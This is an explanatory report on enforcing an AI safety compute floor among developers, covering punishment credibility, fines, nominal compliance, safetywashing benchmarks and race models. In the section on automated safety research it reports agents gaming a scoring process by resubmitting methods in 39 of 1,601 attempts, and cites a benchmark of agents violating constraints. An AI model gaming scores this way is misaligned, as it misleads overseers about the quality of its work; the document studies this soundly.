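The usual threat behind a safety floor is that if one developer stops complying, the others will stop too. Carrying out that threat hurts the developers that complied. With the payoffs used so far, each loses 1 in every quarter of mutual breach, and everyone's models become more dangerous. A developer considering a breach may therefore doubt that its rivals would carry out the threat.

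Suppose two developers respond to a breach by both dropping below the floor for three quarters and then complying again. At a discount factor of 0.873, this deters a breach and costs the innocent developer 2.6. If each quarter with both below the floor also carries a 5% chance of a disaster that ends all profits, two quarters are enough to deter a breach, but they cost the innocent developer 3.7. The risk of disaster makes the punishment harsher, but it also gives the innocent developer more reason not to carry it out.

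### Would members rather forgive?

Game theorists call a set of strategies *subgame perfect* if each player would still want to follow its own strategy after any sequence of events, including an unexpected breach. The grim trigger is subgame perfect because a developer that expects its rival to breach does best by breaching too.

Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, argue that such a threat may still be implausible because players can renegotiate after a breach. Both developers would earn 3 a quarter instead of 2 by resuming the agreement, so both have a reason to do so. A developer that expects this would expect a breach to earn it 5 once and 3 every quarter afterward, so the threat would not deter it.

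An agreement is *renegotiation-proof*, in the weaker of two senses, if it never puts members in a position where all of them would prefer another position the same agreement allows. The grim trigger fails this test because everyone prefers mutual compliance to the mutual breach it imposes. To pass, a punishment must leave at least one member no worse off than if everyone forgave the breach, so that member can refuse to forgive.

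### Short punishments

In *Extremal Equilibria of Oligopolistic Supergames* (1986), the economist Dilip Abreu showed that the most effective punishments that treat all firms alike have a stick and a carrot, meaning that every firm does badly for a short time and then returns to cooperation. According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, firms take part even though it hurts them because failing to punish would prolong the punishment and delay the reward. Abreu (1988) extended the idea to a separate punishment for each player, which restarts if that player refuses to go through with it.

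After a breach, the two developers could use a separate punishment in which the breacher complies alone for two quarters while its rival drops below the floor, and then both comply again. In each of those two quarters, the breacher earns 1 and its rival earns 5. At a discount factor of 0.873, a punishment that starts one quarter after the breach must reduce the breacher's earnings by at least 2.3 to cancel its gain of 2.

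| Punishment | Breacher | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Both breach forever | loses 7.9 | loses 7.9 |
| Both breach for three quarters | loses 2.6 | loses 2.6 |
| Breacher complies alone for two quarters | loses 3.7 | gains 3.7 |

All three punishments are large enough to deter a breach, but the last is the only one the rival has no incentive to waive. The breacher also has reason to accept it. If the breacher complies alone for two quarters and then returns to normal, its total payoff is 19.9. If it refuses, it earns 2 instead of 1 that quarter, but the two quarters start again and its total is 19.4. The breacher would accept a punishment of up to five quarters, but would rather abandon the agreement than accept a longer one.

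Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, prove that in almost any two-player game, sufficiently patient players can reach an efficient outcome that passes the weaker test. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, later found a mistake in one of Farrell and Maskin's proofs and replaced it with a proof that requires slightly stronger conditions.

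Under a safety floor, this punishment rewards the innocent developer by letting it neglect safety. With two developers, one still complies during the punishment, but with five, four might drop below the floor to punish the fifth. It would be safer to make the breacher do extra safety work while the others stay at the floor. A developer that spent 10% of its compute on safety instead of the required 20% might have to spend 35% the next quarter. Its rivals would gain ground while it did the extra work, so they would have little reason to waive the penalty. OPEC+ similarly asks members to make up for overproduction, and Kazakhstan's delays show how easily a breacher can put this off if nobody enforces it.

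Developers could also keep their safety work unchanged and punish a breach with a price war, as Saudi Arabia did. If prices fell so low that every developer earned nothing for a quarter, each would lose 3, which is enough to deter a breach. Each would join the price war if staying out earned it less than 2.6 that quarter.

### When is racing a believable threat?

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh rely on the threat of a permanent race, which is credible as long as the hazard never exceeds (1 − *g*)α, where *g* is the speed of safety progress and α is the profit growth from a company's own progress.

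The limit comes from what a company would gain by refusing to race. Holding back by one unit of capability lowers its profit by a factor that corresponds to α units of growth and delays the danger by at most 1/(1 − g) units of time. With α = 2, g = 0.5 and a hazard of at most 0.7, the company loses 2 by holding back and reduces the total hazard by at most 1.4, so it races. If the hazard can reach 1.2, holding back may reduce the total hazard by as much as 2.4, and the company may prefer not to carry out the threat.

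As long as the hazard stays within the limit, no credible punishment is harsher than a mutual race, which gives both companies their lowest equilibrium payoff. At higher hazards, the threat of a race weakens, but so does each company's incentive to race. Once the effective hazard is above the limit, each company can keep to the safe speed whatever the other has done, so the agreement needs no punishment.

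In the middle range of danger, where both companies earn more by pacing than by racing, a permanent race fails the renegotiation test. But Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium includes a milder response. A company that gets ahead gives up its lead by holding back while its rival develops at full speed, and the two pace together once they are level. The leader will hold back only if it isn't too far above the safety threshold, because otherwise it does better by racing on.

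Under a safety floor, retaliation would mean taking compute away from safety work, which would slow progress on safety. If *g* fell from 0.5 to 0.375, the limit would rise from 1 to 1.25, so developers would be willing to carry out the threat at higher levels of danger, and doing so would cause more harm.

### Fines and deposits

A fine punishes a breach without making anyone's models more dangerous. With the same payoffs, a fine due one quarter after the breach must be at least 2.3 to deter the breach. If the breacher believes the alternative is permanent mutual breach, it will pay up to 7.9 to restore the agreement. *Discounted Stochastic Games with Voluntary Transfers* (Goldlücke and Kranz, 2015) shows that when players can pay one another voluntarily, they can achieve any equilibrium payoff with a simple routine backed by stick-and-carrot punishments.

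Developers that receive the fine have a reason not to waive it. But the developer that broke the agreement might refuse to pay, and then the others would have to carry out the threat behind the fine. They could avoid this by having each member pay a deposit in advance to an independent holder, which would keep the money if a breach were proven.

| How inspectors find breaches | Deposit needed |
|---|---|
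| Always, one quarter later | 2.3 |
| 80% of the time, one quarter later | 2.9 |
| Always, three quarters later | 7.9 |

A compliant developer earns 3 a quarter, so the deposit ranges from about 75% to more than 250% of its quarterly earnings. A developer that is short of cash might be unable to pay the largest deposit, though it may also be the most tempted to cheat.

Who receives a forfeited deposit matters too. If it goes to the other members, they will insist on the penalty but may also make false accusations. If it goes to a safety research fund, they gain nothing from a false accusation but have less reason to press a true one. Either way, an independent evaluator would have to decide whether a breach occurred.

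### Losing access to shared resources

In *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts suggest that AI developers could refuse to share knowledge with a team that ignores safety, or shut it out of a common pool of research and tools. They also mention cyberattacks, which would create dangers of their own. They argue that penalties should grow with the severity of the violation and harm the punisher much less than the offender.

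Members lose little by refusing to share research with a developer that breaches the agreement, so they would probably carry out the threat, but it may still be too weak. An expelled developer no longer has to meet the floor, so if the others continue to comply, it can earn 5 every quarter minus the value of access to the shared research. Expulsion deters a breach only if that access is worth at least 2.3 a quarter, about 75% of what a compliant member earns. Suspending a developer until it has made up its missing safety work would deter a breach even if access were worth somewhat less. Members should keep sharing safety findings with a suspended developer, since withholding them would make its models more dangerous.

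*Who's Driving?* (Young, 2025) proposes a consortium whose members would have much more to lose. Core members would share their model weights (the numbers, learned in training, that make a model work) and register large training runs in advance. If an audit confirmed a serious breach, the offender would automatically lose access to the shared weights and face restrictions on its compute within 72 hours. Smaller breaches would bring warnings, and offenders could earn reinstatement.

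Automatic penalties take effect before members can persuade themselves to forgive the breach. But the 72 hours begin when someone verifies the breach, which could be months after it started. An expelled member could also keep any weights it had already copied. A leader that contributes better models than it receives would lose the least by leaving.

Young assumes that an audit catches a cheating developer 80% of the time and that the benefits of shared knowledge outweigh those of working alone. However, his proof sketch relies on a theorem that assumes players can see every breach. He concedes that a developer might train a small model below the detection threshold and scale it up later.

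*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes an intermediary that arranges deals in which developers share compute, data or research. Each deal carries a Pigouvian fee, a charge equal to the harm the deal does to others, which here is the extra risk from faster development. The fees pay for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. Developers would join voluntarily because the intermediary could arrange deals more cheaply than they could themselves.

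A developer that avoids the fee by dealing directly loses access to future deals. Suppose each developer makes one deal a quarter and gains 3 from it before paying a fee of 1. Avoiding the fee saves 1 once but forfeits 2 in every later quarter, so the threat of exclusion deters this at any discount factor above 1/3. This assumes that the intermediary notices the breach and that excluded developers can't continue to work together. Kapelko expects a small group to spot violations and shun offenders.

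If a catastrophe would be very damaging, a fee that covers the added risk could also exceed the gain from a deal, in which case nobody would sign one and exclusion would be no threat. The proposal also works only if the funded research does little to speed up capabilities. Kapelko shows that once this leakage passes a certain level, no number of extra deals can make the scheme work. The scheme penalizes avoiding the fee rather than breaching a safety floor, so members of a floor would have to make compliance with it a condition of taking part in the scheme.

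### Publicity

Rivals would readily publicise a breach, since doing so takes little money or effort and may win them customers. It is less clear that the publicity would harm the breacher more than the breach had helped it. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts point out that a bad reputation can make it hard to recruit and keep developers. Some of the employees who signed the open letter on pacing might leave a company that broke its promise, but nobody knows how many.

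### Sanctions, rewards and pledges

Evolutionary models track which strategies spread when developers copy whoever does best. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models pairs of developers racing for a large prize. Safe development costs more and moves at speed 1. Unsafe development moves at a higher speed *s*, but an unsafe winner may suffer a disaster and lose everything.

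If *s* is 1.5, what happens without incentives depends on the chance of disaster:

- Below 33%, developers choose unsafe development and earn more that way as a group.
- Between 33% and 78%, they would earn more as a group by developing safely, but unsafe development spreads.
- Above 78%, safe development spreads without any help.

Retaliating in kind doesn't solve the problem in the middle range. A developer that starts safely and then copies its rival falls behind in the first round, so an unsafe rival still reaches the prize first. This seriously weakens the grim trigger when the race is short and the prize is large.

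In the model, sanctions work better than rewards because they slow the unsafe developer down. They can reduce unsafe development even when they slow the punisher just as much, and they work best when they are severe. Rewards speed up developers that act safely, but developers that give them always do worse than safe developers that only receive them. Rewards therefore beat sanctions only in a narrow range of cases, where giving a reward sets the giver back a lot but helps the recipient much more. When both are available, sanctions tend to prevail.

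Strong sanctions can also suppress unsafe development when the chance of disaster is low, which Han and colleagues regard as over-regulation. Rewards don't have this effect. But the model includes only the developers' own earnings, and some of this over-regulation might be worthwhile if harm to the public were included too.

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), Han, Lenaerts and colleagues add the option of a pledge, in which two developers promise each other to act safely and only a developer that breaks its promise is punished. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) compares such pledges with having no incentives and with punishing all unsafe development. Pledges greatly reduce unsafe development in the middle range without discouraging it where the chance of disaster is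 low.

The pledges need effective punishment. Some developers keep their promises but leave punishing violators to others, and when punishment is inefficient, some make the pledge and then break it. An outside institution can impose the sanctions instead of the developers, with similar results.

These models assume that developers see an unsafe choice by the next round and can directly slow whoever made it. Withholding compute might slow a developer that depends on its rivals for chips, but not one that owns its data centres. Developers in the models also make pledges in pairs, and most of those willing to pledge develop unsafely if the other developer refuses. In an industry of five, one refusal could lead the other four to develop unsafely.

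## Can a developer meet the floor on paper while cutting quality?

An inspector who counts chips can confirm that a developer used 20% of its research compute for safety, but not that the work was good. *Nominal compliance* means meeting the floor's measured terms while the quality of the safety work falls. It may save a developer less than an open breach, but it is much harder to prove. Any promise that specifies only a quantity has this weakness, including OpenAI's 2023 pledge to give a safety team 20% of its compute.

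### Measured and unmeasured work

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked how to pay someone whose job has several parts when the employer can measure only some of them. One of their examples is paying teachers according to pupils' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Similarly, a factory that pays by the piece may get more pieces of worse quality.

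In their model, a worker divides limited attention between tasks. Suppose the employer can measure one task perfectly and the other not at all. The best reward for an extra unit of measured work is then

B₁ − B₂ × d,

where B₁ is the value of that unit, B₂ is the value of a unit of unmeasured work, and *d* is how much unmeasured work the worker gives up to do it. For a safety floor, the measured task might be running safety jobs on chips, and the unmeasured one might be careful thought by senior researchers about what to test and what the results mean. If B₁ is 3, B₂ is 5 and *d* is 0.4, the best reward is 1. If *d* is 0.8, it is −1, and rewarding compute does more harm than good.

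Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a stronger result for jobs that are worthless unless the unmeasured task is done, if the worker finds both tasks equally tiring. The best contract is a fixed wage, because even a small reward for the measured task would draw all the worker's attention to it. The proof assumes that people will do some work without extra pay, just as developers would do some safety work without an agreement. Holmstrom and Milgrom think the result explains why contracts for remodelling a home seldom penalise delay. Commercial building contracts often do, and their quality standards are easier to specify and check.

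A floor distorts work less than payment by the piece does, because a developer gains nothing by going above 20%. But a developer that is below 20% near the end of the quarter may still run whatever safety jobs are ready to reach the floor.

The same theory suggests two remedies. An employer can make the competing work less rewarding, as a cap on capability development would do, or give the measured and unmeasured tasks to different people. For example, one team might run the routine tests that fill the quota, while another, with its own senior staff, looks for dangers that the tests miss.

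### Competing on what the agreement leaves out

When companies can't compete on one term, they tend to compete on another. Until 1978 a federal board controlled fares and entry on US interstate air routes. Because airlines could not undercut one another, they offered more flights and roomier seats, so many planes flew partly empty and extra costs used up much of the potential profit from high fares. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, found while the system was still in force that airlines could have charged less and still earned an ordinary return if they had filled more seats, flown each aircraft more and used more efficient planes.

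A regulator set those fares, whereas the members of a safety floor would set their own terms. Passengers also got benefits such as legroom and a choice of departure times. If developers fix the quantity of safety compute and compete by cutting its quality, the public gets less safety than the agreement appears to provide. Members could add terms on staff experience or the length of tests, but each would still have reason to cut back on whatever the terms left out.

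A developer could keep its reported share at 20% in several ways.

| Method | Example | Evidence that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling product work | A project to reduce a chatbot's factual errors becomes "honesty research" | Project records from before the change |
| Counting work it would have done anyway | Security that large customers already demand | Spending before the agreement |
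| Assigning weaker staff or models | New hires design tests that senior researchers used to design | Staff records and repeat tests |
| Rushing tests | A test for dangerous abilities runs for three days instead of thirty | Computer logs and the number of attempts |
| Choosing questions that also advance capabilities | Training a model to check its own reasoning | Effects on capability scores as well as safety scores |

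If the floor covers all safety work, a developer can count work it was already doing without breaching the agreement. But the floor then changes less than it seems to, as with OPEC quotas that are easy to meet.

The quality of a short test is hard to judge even when its dates are known. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers days to evaluate new models, after once giving them months. One person who had tested GPT-4, an earlier model, said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. A shorter test may be better or worse, and an inspector could tell only by examining what the testers tried.

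### What is left of 20%

Suppose our developer with 100,000 research chips reports 20,000 of them as safety compute.

| | Share of research compute, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Reported safety work | 20 |
| Work it would have done anyway | 8 |
| Work that mainly serves the product | 5 |
| Additional safety work | 7 |
| Value of that work at half quality | 3.5 |

A developer that met the floor without cutting quality would have added 12 points to the 8 it was already spending. This one has added the equivalent of 3.5, or 29% of what its rivals expected.

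The result is worse if the decline in quality spreads to the original 8 points. The developer then does 15 points of real safety work at half quality, which is worth 7.5 points, less than the 8 it would have done with no agreement. In this example, the floor does harm whenever average quality falls below about 53%, which could happen if senior researchers had to spread their time over many more projects. The calculation also assumes that half-quality work is worth half as much, but a careless test that misses a dangerous ability may be worse than no test if the developer releases the model because of it.

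### When an audit deters

An audit deters nominal compliance only if the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the saving. A deposit of 2.9 was enough to deter an open breach that gained 2 when inspectors caught it 80% of the time. If cutting quality saves 1 a quarter, half the gain from the open breach, but inspectors catch it only 10% of the time, the deposit must be 11.5, assuming a discount factor of 0.873 and a penalty due one quarter later. That is almost a year's earnings for a compliant developer.

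Inspectors will also sometimes condemn honest work. If they catch poor work with probability *p* and wrongly condemn good work with probability *f*, the penalty *F* deters a saving *S* when

δ(p − f)F ≥ S.

With *S* equal to 1, the requirements are as follows.

| Poor work caught | Good work condemned | Penalty needed | Expected cost to an honest developer each quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 11.5 | 0 |
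| 10% | 5% | 22.9 | 1.00 |
| 40% | 5% | 3.3 | 0.14 |
| 80% | 5% | 1.5 | 0.07 |

Honest developers earn 3 a quarter under the floor and 2 without it. In the second row, wrongful penalties wipe out that entire gain unless the agreement returns the money to its members. Raising the penalty therefore can't make up for inspectors who can barely tell good safety work from bad.

A developer is more likely to be caught if it degrades more projects. An inspector who examines one project in five, and recognises poor work half the time, has a 10% chance of catching any one degraded project. If the developer degrades ten projects and the chances are independent, the inspector has a 65% chance of catching at least one. A developer trying to avoid detection would therefore degrade only the few tests most likely to delay a product. Inspectors would do better to examine those tests every time than to choose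 projects at random.

### Safety scores that follow capability

Members might try to avoid these problems by judging results, for instance with benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. But many benchmarks described as safety tests largely measure general ability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Safetywashing*, named after the practice of presenting capability improvements as safety progress. They combined 12 capability benchmarks into a single score for each of 26 chat models, then checked how closely each safety benchmark correlated with that score. A positive correlation means that more capable models tended to look safer.

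| Benchmark | Subject | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating different groups equally | 33% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests disguised by tricks | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |

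For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability, so a developer could improve its scores on them just by training a larger model.

The choice of formula also affects how easily a developer can report progress. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on a language test. Another measure, which isolates the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, had a correlation of only 20.1%. A developer that wanted to report progress with little safety effort would choose the Brier score.

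A benchmark that correlates strongly with capability can still have some value. More capable models may really hold fewer misconceptions, and that may make them safer in some respects. But the improvement would have come without extra safety work, so it is poor evidence that a developer has met its floor. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good.

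These results come from models released by 2024, and later work finds a weaker link between capability and safety. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a correlation of −0.44 between capability and its misalignment measure in its original 21 models. Across 40 models, including newer ones, the correlation was −0.16, though −0.44 was still within the margin of error. Models with similar capability scores also differed in safety between companies. Something other than general capability affects the results, and a company's safety work may be part of it.

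A company's next model doesn't reliably behave better than its last. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared older and newer models from nine product families in the same 40 scenarios. The rate of misaligned behaviour fell in five families and rose in four, including by 22.8 percentage points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT. A developer therefore can't justify counting capability research towards the floor by arguing that more capable models are safer anyway.

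### Can AI agents do the safety work?

Assigning safety research to AI agents is an easy way to use a lot of compute. Whether it lowers quality seems to depend on how hard the answers are to check.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took one research question from each of two unpublished papers and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and further credit for GPU time. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if they were conference submissions.

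The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed servers and ran hundreds of experiments, and the researchers stepped in only for a software bug and some logistics. But the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had dropped promising ideas after small, weak tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of redesigning the research, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A second system, using GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions, failed in similar ways.

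An inspector looking at the computer logs would have seen a busy research project. Still, two questions are a small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They released the reviews and logs so others can check their judgement.

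*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports much better results from the same model, Claude Opus 4.8. Each team of five agents had up to 48 hours to reduce one of ten known failures, such as deception or sycophancy, in small AI models. Each attempt could use about half an hour of training on one GPU. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the score on a benchmark the agents had not seen, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

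Chen and colleagues also gave 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, up to eight hours each to come up with ideas on seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers earned $150. The comparison favored the agents, though, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

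In a trial closer to a real product, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The resulting model scored 65% on an alignment audit covering the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training.

So a developer that gives safety work to agents isn't necessarily cutting quality. Chen and colleagues studied failures that benchmarks can already measure, and they warn that their results may not extend to open-ended research. The agents in the other experiment had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer. Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem can therefore also arise within the safety budget, because developers that meet the floor with the work agents do well may make rapid progress on known failures and neglect dangers that nobody can yet test for.

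*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that bad work can look good even if neither the developer nor its agents intend to deceive anyone. Training rewards agents for work that human judges approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones those judges miss. Agents built from the same model may also share mistakes, which would make a large number of agreeing studies look like stronger evidence than they are. The argument is mainly theoretical, but it suggests that inspectors should not treat the number of studies as evidence of quality.

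Chen and colleagues' precautions would be useful in an audit of a safety floor. They kept one benchmark hidden, rejected methods that damaged general ability, and made each agent describe its method before seeing the result. They also searched the agents' records for cheating and found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of those cases, an agent had resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. Using several benchmarks also mattered, because the improvements made by agents that optimised only one did not carry over to others.

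### Cheating or honest disagreement?

Two developers can classify the same project differently in good faith. Chen and colleagues count hallucination, in which a model makes claims its source doesn't support, as an alignment failure. A product manager would want to fix it too, because customers dislike wrong answers. Ren and colleagues argue that most tests of truthfulness mainly measure accuracy, which every developer pursues anyway. So in the earlier example, the 5 points that mainly serve the product might be an accounting trick, or they might be research that the developer sincerely considers important for safety.

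Developers can disagree about what counts as safety work in general, not just about a few borderline projects. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that safety tests should assess a model's potential to cause harm, which also depends on who uses it and how. On that view, GPT-5 may be rated less safe than the far weaker GPT-2, since only GPT-5 could help someone design a weapon. A developer that accepts this might spend its safety budget on screening users, while a rival might count only research on the model itself as safety work.

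Members could settle some of these cases in advance by giving partial credit. If research that also helps the product earned half credit, those 5 points would count as 2.5, and the developer would have to find another 2.5 elsewhere. The rule would undervalue some good research, but members would know before the quarter began how their research would be counted.

Records made at the time can help distinguish deliberate degradation from a difference of opinion. If a developer classified a project as product work in January and as safety work in March, just before inspectors counted its safety work, it should have to explain what changed. Internal messages showing that managers shortened a test because they expected the model to fail would be stronger evidence of intent. Weak results alone prove little, because honest research often fails.

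Large penalties suit violations that documents can prove, such as false compute records, abandoned tests or concealed results. Inspectors could publicly criticise poor research without treating it as a breach. Kirgis and colleagues had complete logs of their agents' work but still disagreed about whether the failures came from a lack of creativity, poor judgement or an early fixation on one idea. Inspectors inside a company would have less complete records of human researchers, and would also have to judge whether anyone had done the work badly on purpose.

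## Who breaks the floor first: the leader, the laggard or the outsider?

Inspectors with limited time need to know which developer to watch most closely. A leader's head start makes it easier to keep to a safety floor, but the leader also has the most valuable position to lose if it waits while others advance. A laggard has less to lose, and reducing its safety effort may be its only way to catch up. Developers outside the agreement have made no commitment to the floor, and they gain when members hold back.

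In the quarterly game, the laggard usually has more reason to breach. Suppose the leader earns 4 a quarter if both comply, 5 if it breaches alone and 2.5 if both breach, while the laggard earns 2, 4 and 1.5 in the same cases. By the earlier formula, the leader complies at any discount factor above 0.4, but the laggard complies only above 0.8. Breaching alone would double the laggard's earnings for one quarter, and losing the agreement would lower them by only 0.5 a quarter afterwards. If the laggard has an 80% chance of surviving each quarter, its discount factor is 0.97 × 0.80 = 0.776, which is below 0.8, so it breaches.

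### A lead pays for safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI won't cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. If the winner's AI is safe, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If it causes a disaster, every team gets 0.

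Suppose the leader has capability 0.9, the laggard has 0.7, and both keep to a safety floor of 0.5. The leader wins by 0.4 to 0.2 and has no reason to cut its safety. The laggard can win only by cutting its safety below 0.3. With full enmity (*e* = 1), losing is worth nothing to the laggard, so it prefers winning with just under a 30% chance of avoiding disaster. If *e* is 0.3, losing to the leader is worth 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, so the laggard keeps to the floor.

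In general, a laggard that trails by Δ can beat a leader at floor *s* only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to the laggard, so it breaches the floor if *es* > Δ. Without punishment, the highest floor that holds is therefore Δ/*e*, which equals the size of the lead under full enmity, and no floor holds if the two are level. In the example, the leader ends with a safety level of 0.2 and the laggard with 0, and the chance of disaster is 80%.

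*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a state lagging behind its rival waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology if the two are only moderately hostile or if the laggard isn't very capable. A capable laggard with a bitter rival is more worrying because it may use the technology before catching up.

Armstrong and colleagues' model has a single round, so no firm can retaliate later. It also assumes that a disaster harms all firms equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. In practice, a leader with a large business has more to lose in a disaster than a struggling laggard, which gives the leader another reason to comply.

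### Does it help to know who is ahead?

Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams, more enmity and, more surprisingly, more information about capabilities can all raise the danger. The table gives the chance of disaster in their model with full enmity, when each team draws its capability at random from the range shown. The wider the range, the more skill matters relative to risk-taking.

| Teams and capability range | Nobody knows any capability, even its own | Everyone knows every capability |
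|---|---|---|
| Two teams, 0 to 1 | 50% | 67% |
| Five teams, 0 to 1 | 80% | 83% |
| Two teams, 0 to 4 | 0% | 23% |
| Five teams, 0 to 4 | 20% | 45% |

More teams make a close race more likely, and in a close race the leader can't put much effort into safety without risking its lead. A team that doesn't know how close the race is can't tell whether a small cut in safety would win it the race, so it has less reason to make that cut.

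*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) argues that information can make a race safer or more dangerous. Two states may compete less if they learn that they are far apart, or cut safety to win if they learn that they are close. On balance, the paper finds public information less risky than private information unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. This fits the earlier result, because in Armstrong and colleagues' model the team with the higher score always wins, however small the margin.

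Inspectors of a safety floor could therefore do harm by publishing how capable each developer's unreleased models are. Rivals only need to know whether each developer kept its promise, and a report that a developer spent 21% of its research compute on safety doesn't reveal who is ahead.

### When a leader won't wait

A cap on speed puts more pressure on the leader than a floor does. In the pacing equilibrium of Fudenberg and Koh, a leader holds back until its follower catches up, but only if safety isn't too far behind.

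The size of the lead also matters. The model gives the following limits for the market with fast-growing profits described earlier, with a discount rate of 30% and a constant hazard of 20% a year above the safety threshold. The lead is measured in months of full-speed development.

| Leader's lead | Longest it will pause for safety to catch up |
|---|---|
| None | 19 months |
| 3 months | 9 months |
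| 6 months | Under 2 months |
| 7 months or more | It won't wait, even at the safety threshold |

A leader at the threshold would give up at most 3.6 months of lead if the hazard is 15% a year, but about 14 months if it is 30%. A leader that doubts the danger will therefore keep a lead that a more worried one would give up.

When the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, the leader may also race a little further before it pauses. The follower shouldn't slow down as a courtesy, because a longer wait gives the leader less reason to hold back. These results assume that the follower will pace once it draws level.

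A percentage floor requires a smaller sacrifice from the leader than a cap does. If the leader and the laggard both spend 20% of their research compute on safety, the agreement doesn't help either gain on the other, and the leader can keep its lead. But if the leader also has to pause until its safety tests are finished, the floor works more like a cap.

### Trading technology for restraint

A leader might try to pay a laggard not to race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) explains why this may not work. If the leader pays in instalments, it will stop once the laggard is too far behind to threaten it, and the laggard can foresee this. If the leader pays everything at once, the laggard can take the money and race anyway.

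Their preliminary draft, written at the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes that the leader share technology in exchange for the laggard's restraint. In the model, two states choose in each period whether to do research. Research may produce a discovery, and any discovery may be the breakthrough that wins the race. Research may also cause an accident that harms both states. Under the bargain, only the leader does research, and whenever it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one. The gap stays the same, so the laggard can still go back to racing if the leader stops sharing. If either side breaks the bargain, both race.

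In one worked case, the outcome depends on how many discoveries separate the two states.

| Gap | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 1 discovery | The laggard prefers to race, since it has a good chance of overtaking |
| 2 discoveries | Both keep the bargain |
| 3 or more | The leader prefers to race, since the laggard is unlikely to catch up |

With a 40% chance of a discovery in each period, a gap of two represents about five periods of research.

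This pattern appears when everyday advances are valuable enough that even a laggard with no hope of winning would keep racing. If they are worth less, any sufficiently large gap prevents a race, because either the laggard drops out or the leader shares technology to avoid the accidents the laggard would cause. If they are worth too much, no gap is large enough to prevent a race. Higher stakes for the final breakthrough can make the bargain possible, because a leader with a close rival will then give more to avoid losing.

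The bargain can also survive imperfect monitoring. A laggard that cheats a little doesn't threaten the leader much, and the chance to do so may even persuade the laggard to sign. Large-scale cheating would probably require hiring and equipment that the leader could see.

Stafford and Trager don't model spending on safety, and their laggard gives up the race entirely. A safety floor would only require the laggard to slow down somewhat, so the leader might not need to offer as much. The leader could share tested methods with any developer that keeps to the floor and withhold them from one that doesn't. But the bargain in the example works at only one gap, and AI developers change places often, so a bargain that suits both sides this year might suit neither next year. The exact gap is also only a rough guide, because part of the result comes from calculations for chosen numbers and the model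 counts knowledge in whole discoveries.

### People and language models in the race

In the AI race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, the maximum risk of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 people. After the first round, participants chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10% and 56% of the time at both higher levels. The researchers had planned to compare only the two higher levels, and added the 10% group after seeing how people behaved.

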